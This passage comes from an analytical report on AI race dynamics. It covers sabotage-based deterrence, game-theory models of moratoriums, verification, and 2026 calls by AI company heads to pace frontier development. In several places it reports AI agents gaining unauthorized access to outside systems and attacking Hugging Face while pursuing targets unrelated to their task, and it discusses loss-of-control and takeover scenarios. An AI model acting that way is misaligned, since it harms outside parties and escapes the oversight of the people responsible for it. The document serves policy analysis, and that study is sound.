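Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because an attack that blacks out a country is unmistakable when it happens, while a laboratory could reach full automation without anyone outside noticing.

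Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, warned that poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed, but said this was true of any race to superintelligence. But it is a bigger problem for their plan than for most, because a government that has promised to attack at the right moment needs to know when that is.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a survey of strategies written at MIRI, note that the plan also needs laboratory security to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and sabotage it. No company or government has an obvious reason to aim for that middle level.

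### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection. A rival's threat to destroy a country's AI project gives that country little reason to stop, because stopping also means losing the project.

As an invented example, suppose success is worth 10 to a country, the project costs 1, and rivals have an 80% chance of destroying it. Going ahead is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the country goes ahead. Sabotage alone would deter it only if the chance of destruction were above 90%. If a successful attack also did 5 points of damage to something else the country valued, going ahead would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3, and the country would stop. But then the attackers would be threatening punishment as well as sabotage, and the country might hit back.

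Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop a determined country. The threat of sabotage might push that country away from the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and force it to spend money on defences. If it continued despite warnings and minor sabotage, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a sensible case for delay, but it drops part of the original claim, that fear of sabotage would keep states from trying.

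A threat of sabotage is also hard to believe if the prize is smaller than Hendrycks and his co-authors think. The Lowy Institute doubted that coming second or third in the race for the bomb made so much difference in the Cold War. If AI is similar, a state that falls behind can catch up later, and it would be foolish to risk a war over a data centre. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, questioned whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead, and that no state could base its security on the hope that it wouldn't.

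### How sabotage could escalate

Sabotage is least dangerous when it is secret and limited, but it may not stay that way. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage with them, including in wartime. A national AI project would probably have much better security than today's companies and could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only way left to stop a rival's project. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there.

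Everyone involved would also have to understand the rules. Leaders would stop at the line only if they believed that others considered crossing it intolerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that someone will not understand the rules, as has nearly happened with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics mostly object to superintelligence races in general. They argue that escalation will come anyway if states are rational and do nothing to cooperate, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make it less likely. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

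Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether deterrence or an open race carried the greater risk of nuclear war. They expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. Hendrycks and Khoja, too, hope only to delay superintelligence "for some years", until states can agree on something more stable.

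### The case for three dangers

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treat sabotage as part of a larger problem. They argue that a race exposes the United States to three dangers: China might overtake it, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of AI altogether. Being overtaken is a danger in any race, but it is worse if the race was avoidable. China does not appear to be racing yet, so the United States could provoke a race and then lose it.

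The second danger, war, could arise in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to automate launch decisions. A weak state that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it. Secret hacking could lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because one might not know that the other had already compromised its systems. Because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

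Rendall and his co-authors give reasons to doubt that a state would start a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless would also be hard to justify. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun in its rival's laboratories.

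Whether stopping serves each side depends partly on whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that it could. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or to build a perfect missile shield, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. If he is right, a country that came second could still protect itself, and much of the reason to race or to attack the leader would disappear.

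Rendall and colleagues do not claim to refute Fearon on this point, but they reply that false fears can also cause wars, because a government that believes it may soon lose its deterrent will be quicker to fire in a crisis. They do dispute another of his arguments, that nobody can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. They answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. But if superintelligence is that unpredictable, its advocates cannot be confident that it would defeat nuclear weapons either.

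The third danger, loss of control, grows with the number of developers who are willing to take risks. A 2020 survey found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. When many groups can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that fear of falling behind a rival could lead even careful governments to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

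### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether governments can escape these dangers depends partly on which of two games describes their situation. The first is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

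The second is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, that Katzke and Futerman described. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag and goes after a hare only if he fears the other will leave.

The two games have different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state races even if it is sure that its rival has stopped, so an agreement has to punish racing or reduce what a state gains from it. In a trust dilemma, each state wants to stop if its rival does, so good evidence that the rival has stopped is enough for it to stop too.

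*Against racing to AGI* starts with the race as its advocates see it, a prisoner's dilemma, and changes the values in three steps. Each row of the table shows what one state receives:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race as advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
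| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects five dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Racing also makes alignment harder, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

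The second change lowers the value of racing alone, because the leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals could steal its models, for example. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop a determined attack by a leading state.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant choice after this second change, but this is true only of strict dominance. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing can therefore benefit the state and never leaves it worse off than holding back, so it still has no selfish reason to stop.

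The race becomes a trust dilemma only with the last change, which assumes that two states that hold back will also work together on safety, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. With the final values, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above one third. Under Katzke and Futerman's values for the same kind of game, the threshold was one ninth. Both sets of numbers are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only their ranking. Even the ranking depends on gains from cooperation that the two governments have yet to achieve.

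They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no government is in that situation, partly because they see little sign that China is racing and partly because a state's own choice affects what its rival does.

### How bad losing control has to be

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe before it preferred a halt. Suppose that winning is worth 100, that a halt by both sides is worth 0, and that a state that races has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. If losing control costs *L*, racing while the rival halts is worth

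0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × *L*.

This is above 0 only while *L* is less than 400. A government that considers losing control three times as bad as winning is good would therefore race, but one that considers it five times as bad would keep to the halt out of self-interest, without any threat or inspection.

Now suppose that the rival races anyway. Say that a rival's victory costs the state 50, and that if both race, each is equally likely to win. If the chance of losing control is still 20%, the two choices are worth:

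- Hold back: 0.8 × (−50) − 0.2 × *L* = −40 − 0.2 × *L*
- Race: 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × *L* = 20 − 0.2 × *L*

The 25 is the average of winning 100 and losing 50. Racing is better by 60 points no matter how large *L* is, because the state faces the same risk of disaster whether it races or not. Even a government that expected human extinction from a loss of control would have no selfish reason to hold back alone.

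The result changes if a second racer makes the race more dangerous. If the chance of losing control rises from 20% to 30% when both race, racing is worth 17.5 − 0.3 × *L*, and holding back is better once *L* is above 575. If the chance rises only to 25%, holding back is better once *L* is above 1,175. A government that fears losing control should therefore ask how much its entry would add to the danger.

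### The moratorium model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a May 2026 paper by the philosopher Edward Roussel and six colleagues, turns this kind of reasoning into a fuller model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing is safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. A state that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.

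*Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model that this one builds on, treated a disaster as no worse than a bitter enemy's victory. In this model, *C* can be as large as a government thinks it is. Racing also makes victory more likely. In the paper's main case, with *W* at 1 and little uncertainty about the technology, racing against an equally capable but paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

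The model has four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because the cost of a catastrophe outweighs what they could gain by racing.
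- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the state behind it races to catch up.

For two equally capable states in the main case, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses, and above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Either a joint race or a joint pause can last between those values, in the world of Trust. States therefore need to fear catastrophe much less to agree to pause together than to pause alone.

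The second threshold is so high because pausing alone barely reduces the danger. A racing rival would win 82% of the time, so the chance of a catastrophe would fall only from 15% to about 12%. The paused state's own chance of winning would drop from 50% to 18%.

A lead makes the trailing state less willing to pause, which is awkward for people who want to get ahead of China before offering it a deal. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale of capability, it has an 88% chance of winning when both states pause. The trailing state then joins a pause only if *C* is above about 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two are level, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the trailing state does not, which is the situation in Subversion.

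A pause is easier when losing the race is less terrible. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the trailing state's threshold drops from 3.6 to 2.2. In this model, an American promise to share the benefits of AI would help only if China believed it. Greater uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

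In the model, one state still reaches superintelligence when both pause, only more slowly and with no risk. This "pause" is closer to careful development than to a halt of uncertain length, and a government might value a real halt much less. The model also ends when one state wins, so it leaves out the possibility that the loser goes on to build a dangerous system of its own.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments are coming to see *C* as higher. They cite polls, including one from 2023 in which 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. They also cite President Biden's order on AI safety, but Trump has since revoked it, so their evidence is a better guide to rising public concern than to American government policy.

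The paper had not been peer reviewed when it came out. Two of its authors, including Aguirre, are at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium. Dung is another co-author, so this paper, the Rendall paper and *Against racing to AGI* are not three independent judgements. But the formulas are easy to check, and they show that self-interest favours a moratorium under some conditions. They cannot show what value of *C* the leaders in Washington and Beijing have in mind.

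### What a moratorium would have to verify

Even governments that wanted a moratorium would need to know that the other side was keeping to it. Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "Off Switch" first, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work whenever they decide to. A halt could come later and might last for decades. They compare this plan with three others and judge how much of each danger would remain:

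| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They think the present course will probably lead to human extinction, so someone less worried about losing control would rate the national project more favourably. They also admit that their preferred plan would be hard to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

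An Off Switch would depend mainly on chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized ones. Governments would have to know where these chips were and check that nobody used them for forbidden work. They would also have to protect existing models and research secrets, or a country outside the agreement could steal them and continue development. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions across all their scenarios. Some of the questions about a halt are basic, such as which computers governments would need to monitor once it began.

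Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium but want some of the same tools. They propose that governments track advanced chips from sale to disposal and have manufacturers design them to shut down if moved to an unauthorized place. Barnett and Scher ask how a standoff based on sabotage could develop into an agreement with inspections. The two groups disagree mostly about whether governments will accept inspections before they have frightened one another.

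Inspections would not have to catch every violation to deter cheating. In the first row of the table from *Against racing to AGI*, where the race is still a prisoner's dilemma, a state that secretly breaks a halt gets 4 if nobody notices. If the other side notices in time and resumes its own programme, both get 2. Honest restraint is worth 3, so a state gains on average by cheating only if inspectors would catch it less than half the time. They would have to catch it early, though, because in a fast intelligence explosion a delay of a few weeks might be too long.

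Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which detects cheating, from enforcement, which punishes it. They found few concrete proposals for enforcement beyond severe economic sanctions. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, so researchers are looking for ways to prove that a data centre complies with the rules without revealing what else it does.

Governments could share safety research without solving any of these problems. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to pass on methods that prevent it. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

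## January to early October 2026: Company heads ask for a slower pace

While researchers were working out when two governments might each prefer to stop, the leading AI companies were making their safety promises depend on what their rivals did. Over one weekend in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that AI was improving too fast, but all four kept competing to build it.

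### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it guards against severe harm, so that it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its promise to pause when its safeguards fall behind now applies only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

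Each clause makes sense for a single company. If a dangerous model is already on the market, holding back a similar one may prevent little harm and will probably lose the company customers. But the clauses work badly once several companies have them, because one careless release can then allow more careful developers to lower their standards.

Keeping the promise can also end Anthropic's obligation to pause. Suppose the company is four months ahead and stops for three months to fix a problem while its nearest rival carries on. Its lead is then one month, which is hardly significant, so it may start again whether or not it has fixed the problem. Even if the whole industry adopted such a rule, it would bind at most one company at a time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others.

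### Amodei's January essay and Anthropic's June proposal

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay about the dangers of superhuman AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his belief that humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He wrote that people were about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether their political and social systems were mature enough for it.

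Amodei described this power as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. Quartz counted the phrase 12 times. He also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and Anthropic was as exposed to it as anyone. Still, he wanted companies and governments to "intervene as surgically as possible", and he acknowledged that AI might advance much more slowly than he imagined or that some of the dangers might never appear.

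Anthropic went further in June. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that AI was already speeding up AI research and might soon design its own successors. They thought the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Quartz reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

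Critics doubted that Anthropic wanted a pause. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." The company gave few details. It mentioned treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part in a pause and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. Both conditions are sensible, since a company that stopped without them might only fall behind a rival. But Anthropic could not meet either condition alone, so its proposal did not oblige it to do anything.

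### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests, according to Business Standard. At the end of the month, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,000 people signed it, asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

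Some signatories ran the companies in question. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists Amodei, Clark, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company.

Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safeguards can catch up. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing, but they were not asking anyone to begin slowing down yet. Their main concern was that AI might start to design its successors faster than people could understand or control them. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

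In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes. He compared pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to a car going 65 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off. Another commenter liked the idea but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed limit.

A few signatories wanted more than tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao, with the Manhattan Project in mind, warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, a danger Hendrycks and colleagues had described a year earlier.

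Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. In an essay that month, Hassabis made a more definite proposal for an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. He had asked Google for an ethics board when he sold DeepMind in 2014. The standards body would have a much harder job than an ethics board, because it would have to restrain companies competing with one another.

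### Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He had a "strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue until AI was improving itself. He also believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI system that can do some research tasks that take a skilled person several days.

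Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was the more cautious of the two. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he left before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views.

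Coxon's departure raised a problem for Anthropic's theory of a race to the top. Amodei believes that when researchers choose a company for its responsible practices, its competitors notice and copy those practices. Coxon had chosen Anthropic partly for its caution but concluded that it was not cautious enough.

He also claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that he and his colleagues thought AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His figure is a personal estimate, and other experts would give very different ones. His remark about the plan is stronger evidence, because he would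 be among the first to know if Anthropic had one.

In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh compares Coxon's choice to the one the economist Albert Hirschman described between "exit" and "voice". Someone who thinks an institution is going wrong can leave it or stay and argue. Amodei chose exit in 2020 but then founded a competitor. Coxon was leaving both companies and did not want to help either win.

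### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders should confirm that they had done so. He did not want to halt training or technical progress.

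He still thought the calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compared looking for alignment problems in them to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what could go wrong. He believed the danger would fall greatly if a slowdown gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and researchers spent that time on alignment.

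This explains why a pause in 2023 might have done little for alignment research, but in that year's pause letter the Future of Life Institute also wanted time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits. That work did not depend on having better models to study. By 2026, Amodei was himself asking for common standards and outside evaluators.

Amodei's position is also in tension with Anthropic's original case for building frontier models, which was that safety researchers need the most capable ones. By that reasoning, the next model will always teach them more than the present one. But Amodei now thought researchers already had more to learn than they could absorb at the current pace.

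Two developments had changed his mind. AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective", in his words, and had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

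Of the two reasons, the July incident is better supported, because investigators have documented it in detail, while the forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's own worry. OpenAI agrees that AI is speeding up parts of its research but denies that AI is yet improving itself without human help. Still, the forecast doesn't have to be exact for Amodei's case for slowing down to hold. If safety work takes a fixed number of months and capabilities improve faster each year, safeguards will fall behind whether the dangerous swarm arrives in 2027 or 2029.

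### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders the same sort of access as its employees. They check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to judge whether models are aligned, including during training.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
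3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. He considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, like the one Katzke and Futerman described for countries, evaluators inside each company could provide the evidence the others need before they hold back.

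The second step is harder because it may be illegal. American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn a "naked" agreement to limit output without considering its purpose, so even a compelling safety reason probably would not save it. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Companies would therefore be much safer legally if they agreed to fund safety research together but set their timetables separately, though this would not slow any of them down.

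For this reason, Amodei wanted the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. Companies might then agree on checkpoints, so that a model with a certain dangerous ability could not go further until it passed certain tests. They could also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. He thought regulating all American frontier companies would work best because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

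Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He modelled it on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that a satellite can count missiles but cannot measure self-improvement. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. The article adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests and covered only those that the other side could detect from a distance.

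Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more than a satellite could detect, which is one reason to begin with embedded evaluators. But neither government has said it would let the other's inspectors into its best laboratories.

### Slowing down and pulling ahead

Amodei wanted the United States to slow down without losing its lead over China. He therefore supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against companies that train their models on the answers of American models without permission. Anthropic makes the same case in its paper on what the two countries might look like in 2028. The company argues that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

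The New Indian Express sees a contradiction here. It applies Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model to the essay and places Amodei's plan in the Subversion scenario, where the leader pauses and the trailing state races to catch up. In the model, the trailing state stops racing when it believes a catastrophe would be harmful enough, and taking away its chips does not change that belief.

The paper's formulas support this objection. In the main case, a state that trails by 0.2 will join a pause only if *C*, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, exceeds about 3.6. If the gap doubles to 0.4, the threshold rises to about 4.1, so a wider lead makes China less willing to stop.

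But Amodei has a reason to want the wider gap under the same formulas. If the leader pauses and the other state races, the trailing state wins 38% of the time with a gap of 0.2, but only about 8% of the time with a gap of 0.4. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, so the risk of the trailing state causing one falls from about 6% to about 1%. A longer lead makes an agreement less likely, but it also makes going without one safer. The model omits what China might do to avoid falling further behind, such as sabotage or an attack.

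In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those unimportant, he adds, there would be little reason to assume the United States could still control it.

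Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's plan. The Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to keep an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The reaction shows how easily a proposal to slow down can look like part of the race if it comes with more export controls. However, a newspaper's reaction is a poor guide to what a government would accept in private.

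### How rivals and the president replied

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and he promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. In an interview with *Fortune*, he acknowledged that AI might escape human control and suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action.

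Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He also shared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. But he did not think research itself was likely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public.

Musk's version would not address much of what worried Amodei. A company can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. Keeping the best systems inside a few companies would also increase the risk of the secret seizure of power that Forethought described, because fewer people would know what those systems could do.

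Hassabis said the essay pointed to the "right path forward" at a "critical moment" and connected it to his own plan for a standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, who had written in August about slowing the country's rivals, did not join them.

President Trump rejected the idea. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters at his golf course in Ireland on 13 September, and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said that the government could add guardrails, but that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that would not happen. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

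Trump and Bessent were repeating the belief behind the race argument, that the winner takes everything. In the moratorium model, a trailing state becomes much more willing to pause if the loser keeps part of the benefits, so American officials make an agreement harder when they tell Beijing that the loser will get nothing. Altman tried to appeal to the president's ambition, writing, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho."

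Trump also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express replies by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation usually benefits the industry it covers. If Stigler is right, company heads may ask for rules because they expect to profit from them. That would explain their request even if fear of AI is not a hoax, but it would also be a reason to read their proposals closely.

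### What the companies did

OpenAI has done the most to slow itself. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed its wider development. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "critical". OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

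The August pause delayed some work by weeks, but OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September. Five days later, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In late September, after further trouble with its agents, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved Astra's successor, which it had planned to release in October.

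These pauses are the best evidence against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone, because OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. But OpenAI paused in response to its own incidents and test results. It has not tried the more demanding restraint that Amodei described, in which a company slows down for a year or two so that alignment research can catch up.

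Anthropic's conduct is also mixed. It accepted outside evaluators before anyone else did, but did so while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he writes that Amodei is very concerned about the dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, by contrast, said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

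xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development and infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits, although Altman was about to welcome outside evaluators voluntarily. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government has yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he would like such a policy but that "right now we don't have one".

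### Nobody wants to slow down first

The companies' main defence is that none of them can slow down for long unless the others do too. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, describes their view as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September essay.

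A slowdown would also hurt many people who do not work for these companies. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. A government that forced a slowdown would have to explain the losses to voters, who would not see any catastrophe it had prevented.

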